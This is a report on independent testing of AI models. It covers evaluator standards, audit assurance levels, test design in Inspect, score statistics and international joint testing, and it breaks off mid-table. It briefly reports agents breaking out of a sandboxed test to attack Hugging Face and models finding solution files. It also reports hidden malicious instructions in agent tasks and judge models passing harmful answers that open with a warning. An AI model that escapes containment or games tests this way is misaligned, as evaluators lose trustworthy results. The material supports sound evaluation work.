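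Sharing tests also saves labour. If a good test takes two people three months to build, ten organisations that each build their own will spend 60 person-months in total. If one builds it and shares it with the rest, the total is six. Government testers already use tests that others built. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded several tests of AI agents after a call for proposals in November 2023. The UK and US AI institutes used some of them, including a set of hacking exercises called Cybench, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

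### AEF-1

AEF-1 sets out the conditions under which evaluators should work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and a checklist.

The standard calls for enough access and resources. According to Adan and colleagues, this means that evaluators can at least send the model any query, and ideally inspect its internal workings. They also need the computing power to explore and repeat tests, and the time to be thorough. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to write AEF-1, asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what somebody could extract if the safeguards failed. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge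 something, it says so in its public report.

Evaluators must also minimise conflicts of interest and disclose those that remain, and their payment can't depend on their findings. SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some tests, takes no money for others, and reports which arrangement applied. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that this part of the standard is far too weak, because its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and because it can't stop a developer from using future access to influence evaluators. In his hypothetical example, a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary halfway through an evaluation.

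California's legislators seem to share his concern about jobs. AEF-1 could copy the limits in their new register law on past and prospective jobs with a client, although these would shrink an already small pool of experts. Where a long ban would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it. Future access is harder to deal with, because a developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator back, and no checklist the evaluator fills in will prevent that.

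Analytic autonomy means the evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis, the interpretation and the write-up. For example, an evaluator of the pharmacy chatbot could add questions in Turkish even if the company had asked only about English. Transparency means giving readers enough detail to interpret the results. SecureBio, for example, reports which tests it ran, what software and settings it used, which versions of the model it had access to and for how long.

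AEF-1 limits transparency where publication would expose sensitive information, such as trade secrets or material that could help somebody make a weapon. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance so that they can point out confidential business information, but it doesn't let them remove unfavourable results. It also tells readers whether anything it left out materially affects the conclusions. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether it had withheld dangerous information, such as a virus sequence, or an unfavourable result.

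The AI Evaluator Forum has since called for further conditions for evaluators who work inside frontier companies, in an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum says these evaluators should do no other significant business with the companies, and each company should admit several evaluation organisations and encourage them to explain where their conclusions differ. Admitting several organisations would weaken the leverage that worries Bak-Coleman, since a developer that dropped one critic would still have others inside the company.

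An evaluation can meet all these conditions and still be poor, for example because it relies on 20 badly written questions. Even a good evaluation may support only a modest conclusion.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can catch | What they can miss | Rough cost |
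|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Anything the company hides, and abilities that take skill to bring out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least, with grey-box access, internal records and interviews across the company | Sloppy practice, and favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
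| 3, high | Several years, with white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

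An auditor at the lowest level might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the next level, the auditor would rerun some of the company's tests and check whether the company followed its release procedure. From the third level up, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues want the lowest level to be the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 to be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become workable by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. Investigations don't always fit a single level. METR's inquiry at OpenAI that summer included staff interviews and incident records, as at level 2, but lasted only weeks.

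The levels draw on financial auditing and arms control. Nobody has yet compared AI audits at different levels to see how many more faults the more expensive ones find, but the levels already make it harder for a company to present a three-week test as proof that it is safe.

### Advice from governments and developers

Outside testers often have only days before a release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), describes testing in stages to deal with this. The institute starts with automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and the report. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another week or two on manual work and some expert red-teaming. The most serious cases get several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps a human uplift study.

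This reserves the scarcest experts for the models where they are most needed. But evaluators may never run the slow tests on a model whose dangerous abilities don't show up in the quick ones. The institute listed such false negatives as an open scientific question, and it also warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

The institute also saves time by preregistering its tests. Staff write and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they receive the model. *PREP-Eval v1.0* offers a similar step-by-step protocol for small teams and newcomers. Evaluators who use it must document and justify any departure from their plan, which makes it harder to report only the tests that came out well.

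The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, describes three ways for an outside assessor to confirm a company's safety claim. The assessor can rerun the company's tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. Each method catches different mistakes. Rerunning a biology test may expose a coding error, but it will not reveal that the questions cover textbook microbiology rather than how to make a weapon. The forum says assessors usually concentrate reruns on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.

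AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing* agree that assessors need subject expertise, a suitable version of the model and documented methods with stated limits. UK AISI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about access. UK AISI wants a version without safeguards, which it considers essential to finding out what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a version with limited safety training may be helpful, but wants assessors to get "only the minimum information necessary". The Forum's members own the models and would suffer from a leak, while evaluators do better work, and win more of it, when they have wide access.

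The agreement between AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing* is weak evidence that either is right, because Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster, George Balston and Michael Chen helped to write both. Developers and evaluators accept the same basic requirements, which is stronger evidence because their interests differ.

Governments have gone into more detail about automated tests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported in February that its AI centre had released draft best practices for public comment. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a guide for new third-party evaluators that builds on this draft. UK AISI reported that the institutes thought report templates could be useful but left open how flexible these should be, since evaluations vary so much.

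### One evaluation in Inspect

UK AISI writes its tests in Inspect, an evaluation harness it created for its own staff and made freely available. If the pharmacy replaced its chatbot with an agent that can look up a customer's record, check the stock and suggest a product, an evaluator could use Inspect to measure how often the agent makes a safe choice.

She begins with a dataset of 200 tasks, each with an input and a target. One input is a message from a customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants something for a headache. The target is for the agent to suggest paracetamol and not ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding.

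Inspect then runs the model's attempt through a sequence of steps called a solver. A simple solver sends the model a question and takes the reply as its answer. An agent needs a loop in which the model requests an action, Inspect carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit the evaluator has set.

The agent acts through tools that the evaluator writes, such as one that searches invented customer records and another that checks an invented stockroom. If the agent also runs code, it does so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistaken command can't damage the evaluator's computer or reach a real pharmacy. The sandbox also protects the score. The International Network's guidance warns that models may look up answers online or find solution files left in the test environment, and it recommends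 disabling internet access unless the test needs it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to isolate them, so the evaluator should check the sandbox before relying on it.

When the agent submits an answer, a scorer compares it with the target. If the answer is a product code, the scorer can look for an exact match. If it is a paragraph of advice, a second language model can grade it against a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain.

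Inspect logs all this, including the messages, tool calls and scores. The network advises evaluators to keep the grading model's log too, and to record the model version, the company that served it, the exact code and every relevant setting. If the agent's supplier disputes a failure six months later, the evaluator can use the log to show that the agent read the wrong customer's record. The network also recommends starting with small runs, because a bug found after five tasks wastes much less work than one found after 200.

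### What a score of 62 per cent means

The agent solves 124 of the 200 tasks, or 62 per cent. If the tasks are a random sample of the situations the evaluator cares about, the standard error is the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200, or about 3.4 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 55 to 69 per cent.

If the pharmacy's contract requires the agent to solve 65 per cent of such tasks, this test can't show whether it meets that requirement. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many tasks, or 800. Running the same 200 again would reduce the effect of random variation between the model's attempts, but not the uncertainty that comes from having picked those 200 tasks.

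Comparisons between agents are more precise when evaluators use the same tasks. Suppose one agent solves 124 of 200 tasks, or 62 per cent, and a rival solves 136, or 68 per cent. If the two agents faced different sets of 200 tasks, the standard error of the six-point difference would be about 4.8 points, and chance could easily explain the gap. If they faced the same set, the evaluator could look at the tasks on which they differed. If the rival alone solved 20 tasks and the first agent alone solved eight, the standard error would fall to about 2.6 points, and the 95 per cent interval for the rival's lead would run from about 1 to 11 points. The evaluator could then conclude that the rival is probably better.

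Tasks used to adjust the test to suit the model can't also give a reliable final score. Someone who tries thirty prompts on the same 200 tasks and reports the best score is partly reporting luck. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in testing what models can do. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five tasks, using 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and holding back 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. If the evaluator holds back 50 of her 200 tasks, a score of 62 per cent has an interval from about 49 to 75 per cent. She would need 800 tasks in total to keep 200 for the final score at that ratio. However, the network notes that the absolute number usually matters more than the percentage, so a large collection needs a smaller share for tuning.

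### What the software leaves to the evaluator

Inspect can query the model, handle errors, run the tools, apply the scorer and calculate a standard error, but it can't establish whether the 200 invented customers resemble real ones. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises that tests should represent the system's purpose and reflect real interactions with users. Real customers misspell drug names and forget to mention some of the drugs they take, so an agent's good results on 200 tidy messages may not carry over to them.

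The evaluator also chooses how many attempts to allow. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task on any one attempt, it will score about 30 per cent with one try per task, but about 83 per cent with five independent tries if one success is enough. The single-try score is right for a pharmacy agent, which usually gets one chance with each customer, while the five-try score is better for a hacking test, because a criminal can keep trying. Whether to switch off the safeguards also depends on the purpose of the test, and an evaluator studying what customers will experience should leave them on.

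Automatic scoring can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can readily score. A machine can easily check whether the agent picked the right painkiller, but may be less able to judge whether the agent should have noticed that the customer was confused. In its guidance, the network warns of this problem and advises evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate grading.

Identifying the model takes some care, because different companies can serve the same model with different abilities, for example if one has compressed it to save money. Evaluators should compare a few early results with published scores and investigate large differences.

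Evaluators must then interpret the result. A score of 62 per cent is impressive if newly qualified pharmacists solve 60 per cent of the same tasks, but alarming if they solve 98 per cent. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to state why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to. The network's guide is useful for someone running an existing test for the first time, but it doesn't cover interpreting results or designing new tests, the tasks for which experienced evaluators are hardest to replace.

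### Other test software

Inspect is one of several free programs, and they do different jobs.

| Software | Maker | Main purpose | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Running and scoring tests of models and agents | MIT |
| Project Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Testing and red-teaming applications built on language models | Apache 2.0 |
| AI Verify | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Checking an AI system, and the way a company manages it, against governance principles | Apache 2.0 |
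| Dioptra | NIST | Experiments on how attacks and defences affect machine-learning models | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Automating attacks on generative AI for red-teaming | MIT |
| Japanese evaluation tool | Japan AI Safety Institute | Checking systems against the institute's own evaluation guide | Open source |

All these licences let others use and adapt the software, including for paid work. An evaluator of the pharmacy's agent could run her 200 tasks in Inspect, use PyRIT to generate hundreds of attempts to trick the agent into recommending a dangerous dose, and work through AI Verify's questions about who approves updates. If the agent ran on a Microsoft model, she would be testing it partly with Microsoft's software, but she could at least read the code.

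The best evidence of current standing is for Inspect and Moonshot. The network's July 2026 guidance recommends them as examples of software that reduces coding errors and makes results easier to reproduce, and notes that both come with many public tests installed. The other programs may still be in use, even though they aren't among the guidance's examples. PyRIT, for instance, is made solely for red-teaming, which the guidance doesn't cover. An official recommendation also doesn't show how many evaluators use a program or whether it helps them find more faults.

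Most such software deals with only one part of an auditor's work. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025), by Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, draws on interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems and a survey of 435 tools. Many of the tools helped users set standards or evaluate a system, but the study found too little support for discovering harms or getting anyone to act on audit findings.

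Thirty-five interviews can show what auditors lack but not how common each problem is, and the survey is too old to cover the newest software for testing agents. The survey's conclusion still fits most of the programs in the table, which help an evaluator test the pharmacy's agent but not collect complaints from customers who received bad advice or make the supplier fix the fault. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that few evaluation resources both cover the whole process and are ready to use.

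### When everyone uses the same test

Organisations that share a test also share its mistakes. A scorer might expect "500 mg" and mark "0.5 g" wrong, although it is the same dose. If that happens on eight of the 200 pharmacy tasks, every organisation that uses the scorer will understate the agent's performance by four percentage points. Five organisations could then get nearly the same wrong figure, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Automatic scorers can also be less reliable in less widely used languages.

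The usual remedy is to have people check a sample. A pharmacist who marks 50 randomly chosen answers has about a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one of the eight wrongly scored answers. The International Network recommends comparing automatic grades with human judgements, and suggests using several grading models or rubrics. At the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues want teams with no shared dependencies to verify the same claims independently. This takes more labour than sharing, so it makes most sense for important conclusions.

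Developers may also be tempted to train their models on questions very similar to those in a public test, and a model may see the test questions themselves by accident during training. SecureBio therefore keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. If a model solves 80 per cent of 150 shared tasks but only 60 per cent of 50 private ones, the 20-point gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The private tasks might be harder, which the evaluator can check by seeing whether other models show the same gap.

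SecureBio also adds canary strings, which are distinctive sequences of characters, to its tests to help detect whether tasks have leaked. It forbids companies from training on any part of its tests, and gives them overall statistics instead of results for each task so that they can't work on specific answers. It doesn't have to rely entirely on their promises, because a company that trained on the shared tasks would still be tested on the private ones.

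Outsiders can't check the questions in a secret test for errors. A trusted host can reduce this problem. In 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on unreleased data in a closed environment, with common measures and scoring. Many developers can use the same hidden test, so NIST has more reason to check the questions carefully than a small organisation that will use them only a couple of times. But everyone who relies on the test also depends on NIST's judgement about what to ask.

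Free software also needs upkeep, because developers withdraw old models, change how outsiders connect to new ones and release agents that need different tools. If each of 100 shared tests takes two days a year to repair, the repairs take 200 days, nearly a full-time job. Large institutions support Inspect, Dioptra and PyRIT, but a test that a doctoral student wrote for a paper may have no maintainer once the student graduates. The network advises evaluators to document their code, number its versions and build it from interchangeable parts. This makes repairs easier, but somebody still has to do them. Funders could help by including several years of maintenance in grants for new tests, and by paying to fix good old tests before funding new ones.

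Small organisations may be unable to use the software even when it works, because they need someone who can program in Python to use Inspect and money to run the models. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, three attempts at each of 200 short questions, using 2,000 tokens per attempt, would cost $12. If each attempt were a long agent task using a million tokens, the same test would cost $6,000, and an evaluator who found a bug after the full run would have to pay that again.

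The network acknowledges this problem but has not solved it. It left open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and which of its many recommendations a poorly funded evaluator should follow first. UK AISI has released an Engineering Playbook, which it presented to the other institutes in Seoul in July 2026. Simpler guides may help people who can already program, but a shared service that ran tests on request would help more for those without engineers or a computing budget. However, its operator could decide whose tests to run and on which models.

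## Joint testing between countries and who controls it

Governments already run something like a shared testing service. In a joint testing exercise, several national AI safety institutes design, run and report a test together, and one or two of them usually run the models for the rest. A small institute can therefore take part in an evaluation that it may be unable to conduct. For example, someone who writes twenty questions for a test of the pharmacy chatbot has taken part, but to conduct the test she would also have to decide what counts as a dangerous answer, put the questions to the model, interpret the scores, and be able to repeat all of this after the next update.

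The exercises come from a network of ten members, set up in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network has since refocused on the science of evaluation and renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK coordinates it in 2026.

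### Three exercises

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore and Japan for languages, UK for cybersecurity | Singapore for leaks and fraud, UK for cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B for languages | Two unnamed models in each strand |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension and a multilingual test | Requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, plus hacking tests | Office and web tasks with a risk of fraud or leaks, plus hacking tests |
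| Languages | 14 in the multilingual test | Ten | Nine for leaks and fraud |

In the pilot, three institutes gave Meta's Llama the same maths problems and got different scores. Singapore measured 89.9 per cent accuracy and the US 96.4, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams shared their code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its final answers in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent. Scores on the reading test ranged from 73 to 83 because the US had spent longer improving its instructions to the model, not because anyone had made a mistake. Debugging can't remove that kind of difference, so institutes have to agree beforehand how much help to give a model.

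The second exercise showed that a translated test can miss differences in local laws and customs. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had native speakers check the translations. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. By that standard, some prompts no longer tested misuse, such as one about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016.

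Testing agents in several languages was harder still, because the institutes had to translate the agents' tools as well as their tasks. If a translator changes a customer's name in the task but not in the invented database, the agent fails for reasons unrelated to safety. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and that reviewers missed some mismatches. On average, the larger model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the smaller one in 23 per cent. Each language had only 156 tasks, each run once, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

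The hacking strand also had faults. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which alone made four of ten attempts fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. A more capable model would probably have worked around many of these faults, but the scores may still understate what the two models could do.

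### Where automated scoring failed

In both later exercises, a language model judged the answers and people then checked its verdicts. In the February 2025 exercise, the judge and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent. A disagreement rate can hide how many unacceptable answers the judge missed. Japan's reviewers found 111 unacceptable answers among 800 that the two tested models gave to one set of Japanese prompts, and the judge caught only 52 of them. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted, so all its errors made the tested models look safer.

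According to Vij and colleagues, the judge and the human reviewer disagreed most often because an answer began with a warning and then helped anyway. One model, asked whether a named man's lock of hair could be used for a DNA test, recommended legal advice but also explained which hairs would work. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer did not. In Kiswahili, the judge sometimes missed plain refusals, including one that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

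Agents were harder to judge. Depending on the language, reviewers disagreed with the better judge on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and with the weaker one on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The weaker judge's developer says it supports only English, so its poor results in Kiswahili are unsurprising. But some errors had little to do with language. For example, both judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

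Human verdicts are not a perfect standard either. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed in the second exercise, and one reviewer sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. The reviewers could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own. For the third exercise, Singapore kept the judge's verdicts on a separate sheet.

### A different design in 2026

Adan and colleagues looked for further exercises up to October 2026 and found none by the whole network. But two members have tested agents together since then. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested whether agents mishandle private data during ordinary work, such as onboarding a new employee or processing a refund. The institutes agreed on 12 tasks and the main scoring criteria, then each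 built its own test environment and ran the agents itself. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely.

Korea's role grew from February 2025, when it did translation and annotation and the reports record no model runs by Korea. That July it tested models of different sizes and settings, and by June 2026 it was running a complete evaluation. The joint exercises may have contributed little to this, since Korea could have built the capacity anyway, but its progress shows that an institute can start with annotation and go on to run complete evaluations.

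### Who designs the test and who supplies it

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control in such arrangements. Design authority is control over what an evaluation tests and how. It includes framework authority, the power to set the definitions of harm, the measures and the scoring, and content authority, the power to contribute tasks, data or languages within someone else's framework. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that the evaluation needs. An evaluator has it if nobody can withdraw those resources at will during the project. Adan and colleagues therefore count a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control, but free cloud credits as only partly under it.

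Combining the two gives four configurations.

| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls it, at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator leads the design | Dependent innovation | Constrained independence |
| Others lead the design | Extractive collaboration | Execution without design |

Each configuration needs a different remedy. A team in dependent innovation needs resources that nobody can take away. More computing power would help a team in extractive collaboration run other people's tests, but it would not give the team a say in what those tests measure. The EU's AI Office was in the fourth configuration in July 2025. It was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), but Adan and colleagues found no record that it had designed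 any part of them.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They examined 47 candidates in detail and kept 12. Three researchers coded each one separately, then resolved their disagreements. Two of the 12 are Kenya's contributions to the joint exercises.

| Project | What it did | Design | Infrastructure | Independence |
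|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extractive collaboration** | | | | |
| Joint exercise, February 2025 | Tested refusals in ten languages, including Kiswahili | External | External | None |
| Joint exercise, July 2025 | Tested agents, partly on Kenyan fraud tasks | Partly African | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google Research | Measured cultural bias in medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
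| Barcelona ultrasound study | Tested a Spanish model on scans from five African countries | External | External | Not assessed |
| **Dependent innovation** | | | | |
| Uhura | Tested science knowledge and truthfulness in six languages | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | Tested models in 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Tested models in 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
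| Qhala | Criticised OpenAI's medical benchmark | African | None used | For the critique only |
| Rwandan review | Reviewed studies of AI in universities | African | None used | For the analysis only |
| **Constrained independence** | | | | |
| Lelapa AI | Built and tested a small language model | African | Partly African | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Tested speech recognition in two languages | African | African | High |
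| SAfriSenti | Tested sentiment analysis in five languages | African | African | High |

The African research community Masakhane designed the Uhura test but depended on access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to run it. The team used the companies' public services, with free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published freely, but either company could have ended its access. IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources of money, computing or model access, and its organisers had to apply for each one separately.

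Sunbird and SAfriSenti are the only projects that held both kinds of authority, and neither needed much equipment. Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a model needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 hours of high-end processor time, or about $60 at an assumed $3 an hour. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding. They used their own computers and some paid cloud services to study more than 115,000 tweets, which native speakers volunteered to label. Lack of hardware doesn't explain the other cases either. The Barcelona team ran its study on a single consumer graphics card, yet the African hospitals that supplied scans had no recorded part in the analysis.

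But both projects could work without a developer's permission. Sunbird trained the models it evaluated, so it was a first party in the usual sense, and SAfriSenti adapted models that were already public. Neither project shows that an African institute could test a frontier model before release. None of the 12 projects documents access to an unreleased model or to the internal workings of a proprietary one.

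Some of the labels also fit badly. "Extractive collaboration" is an odd name for the Georgia Tech study because nobody in Africa seems to have collaborated on it. The study took its information about African herbal remedies from published sources and had no author at an African institution.

### Kenya and Canada

Adan and colleagues also coded the role of every network member in the three exercises. This produced 29 records, ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third, which the US did not join. The last two columns of the table count exercises.

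| Institute | Designed or led a part | Ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, UK | 3 each | 3 each |
| Australia | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 1 |
| US, Japan, Korea | 1 each | 1 each |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's role in designing the joint tests grew during 2025, which gave it more say over their content. In February its staff annotated Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. Five months later they built ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, translated the whole set into Kiswahili and helped analyse the hacking results. Apart from the lead institutes, only France's also contributed new tasks.

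Singapore still ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, wrote the annotation guides and led the analysis. Of the four institutes besides the leads that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya's has no record of running models. Its staff were also best placed to notice that the judges were misreading Kiswahili. They could report the problem, and they recommended adjusting the judges for such languages, but there is no record that they could make that change themselves.

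Canada's position was similar, although it is far richer. Its staff handled translation, annotation and analysis for Cantonese and Farsi, and no report mentions them running a model. They still contributed one of the third exercise's most useful findings, which shows that annotators can do serious analysis without controlling the infrastructure. When attackers hid malicious instructions in otherwise innocent tasks, the agents seemed safer in Farsi than in English if judged by pass rates alone. The Canadian team found that the agents were often just failing to carry out the harmful instructions, and predicted that the agents would become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

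### How far the evidence goes

Adan and colleagues' definitions partly guarantee that independence follows control of infrastructure. They argue that the cases still add something, because design authority alone never produced more than partial independence, but their coding rules guarantee that result too. They rate a team's independence as partial if it controls design and publication but relies on resources that others can withdraw, and as high only if it also controls how the tests run. A team without infrastructure therefore could not have scored higher. Better evidence would show whether teams that control their infrastructure publish more unfavourable results, or repeat their tests more often when a new model comes out.

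The 29 records are also incomplete. Seven are blank because the pilot's report names only its three leads. Adan and colleagues stress that "not documented" means unreported, since reports may describe the leads' work more fully than anyone else's. Official accounts also differ on who led the July 2025 exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a third lead, while Seah and colleagues credit Singapore and the UK. If the department is right, Japan led the exercise but has no record of running models in it, which would be an exception to the pattern that leads always run them.

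Scoring was also not consistently worse for languages whose speakers had less control over the testing. Adan and colleagues point out that the judges in the agent tests did worst on languages whose speakers had little say in the exercise, but they don't claim that one caused the other. In the previous exercise, however, the judge did worst on Japanese, although Japan was one of the leads, and the judge's disagreement rate for Kiswahili was below 5 per cent.

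Dividing the work may also be sensible. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argued in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network should choose work that suits the institutes' strengths and gains from collaboration. The July 2025 report lists four authors from Kenya and twelve from Singapore. Kenya's small team probably adds more by writing fraud tasks than by duplicating Singapore's software. Having one institute run every test also keeps comparisons between languages free of the differences in settings that distorted the maths scores in the pilot.

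The pilot also supports having more than one institute run the same test. If Singapore alone had run the maths problems, nobody would have had a reason to question its figure of 89.9 per cent. A second institute running the same test takes some labour and may catch errors that the first can't see. Permanent specialisation is also risky for the specialist. If a bank in Nairobi found that its new agent was leaking customers' data in Kiswahili, the Kenyan government would want a test within days, but the network has not published a joint exercise for more than a year.

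So the division of labour in July 2025 was probably reasonable for a single exercise. Adan and colleagues make a stronger point about what remains after it. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team, a multi-year mandate and new experience in designing tasks, but the published record shows no computing resources of its own for testing the next model.

### What would leave capacity behind, and what it would cost

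The first condition Adan and colleagues propose for future exercises is that every participant should get model access and computing power directly, instead of working on results from the lead's platform. This would cost little for simple tests. The full set of prompts in the February 2025 exercise has 699 items, and running it once on two models would cost about $14, assuming 1,000 tokens per item and $10 per million tokens. Checking the 1,398 answers at two minutes each would take a Kiswahili speaker more than a working week, so labour would be the main expense.

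Testing agents can cost far more. The hacking strand had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At the same price, one full run on one model could cost nearly $30,000. If the lead paid for nine other institutes to do this, the bill could reach $270,000 per model. It would be wiser for one or two of them to repeat the whole run and for the others to repeat a sample. If the model were unreleased, the lead would also have to persuade the developer to trust more institutes with it, and the developer might respond by giving everyone less access.

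A participant should also lead at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its measures and scoring. The lead institutes would give up some control over quality and the timetable, and scores from different families might not be comparable. The loss of comparability may be small, since Seah and colleagues already consider pass rates for each type of risk more meaningful than one overall figure. If each exercise has two leads, all ten members would need five exercises to get a turn, so giving participants smaller parts would be quicker. For example, Kenya could have led the fraud tasks in July 2025 while Singapore kept those on leaks.

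Access should last several years, on written terms that participants can see. This is easy to arrange for open-weight models, because an institute can keep using a model it has downloaded. For proprietary models, the lead can't guarantee access that the developer may withdraw, and it would have to commit money beyond its current budget. It could at least state when access ends and who decides on renewal. The July 2025 report includes neither detail for Kenya.

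The last condition is the right to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools. Vij and colleagues put their data in a public repository alongside Moonshot, the free software used to run the tests, and anyone can download the two models, so Kenya could already repeat most of the February 2025 exercise without asking Singapore. A written right would matter more for private tests and for disagreements. If Kenya published a harsher verdict on a model than Singapore did, both institutes would have to explain the difference in public, which would be useful to everyone else even if it was awkward for them.

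Some material can't be shared so freely. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal for evaluators to be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive data on weapons and hacking. A participant could still be allowed to reuse such data securely but not release it.

The lead institutes don't have to meet all these conditions at once. In the next exercise, Kenya could run its own ten fraud tasks while Singapore runs the full set. At a million tokens per task, one attempt at all ten would cost about $100. Singapore's larger expense would be the staff time to compare the two sets of results and find out why they differ, as the three institutes did with their maths scores in 2024.

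## Where evaluators work and how their careers run

The people who run joint tests for governments mostly work for ministries or public research bodies. Other evaluators work for non-profits, universities or firms that sell assurance, and since October 2026 a few have worked inside the developers they assess. A biologist might want to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Before accepting a job, she should ask what secret information she would see, whether she could publish a bad result, what she would earn, whether her post would still exist in three years, and who could put pressure on her employer.

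### Four kinds of employer

| Employer | Secret information | Freedom to publish | Pay | Continuity | Who can apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
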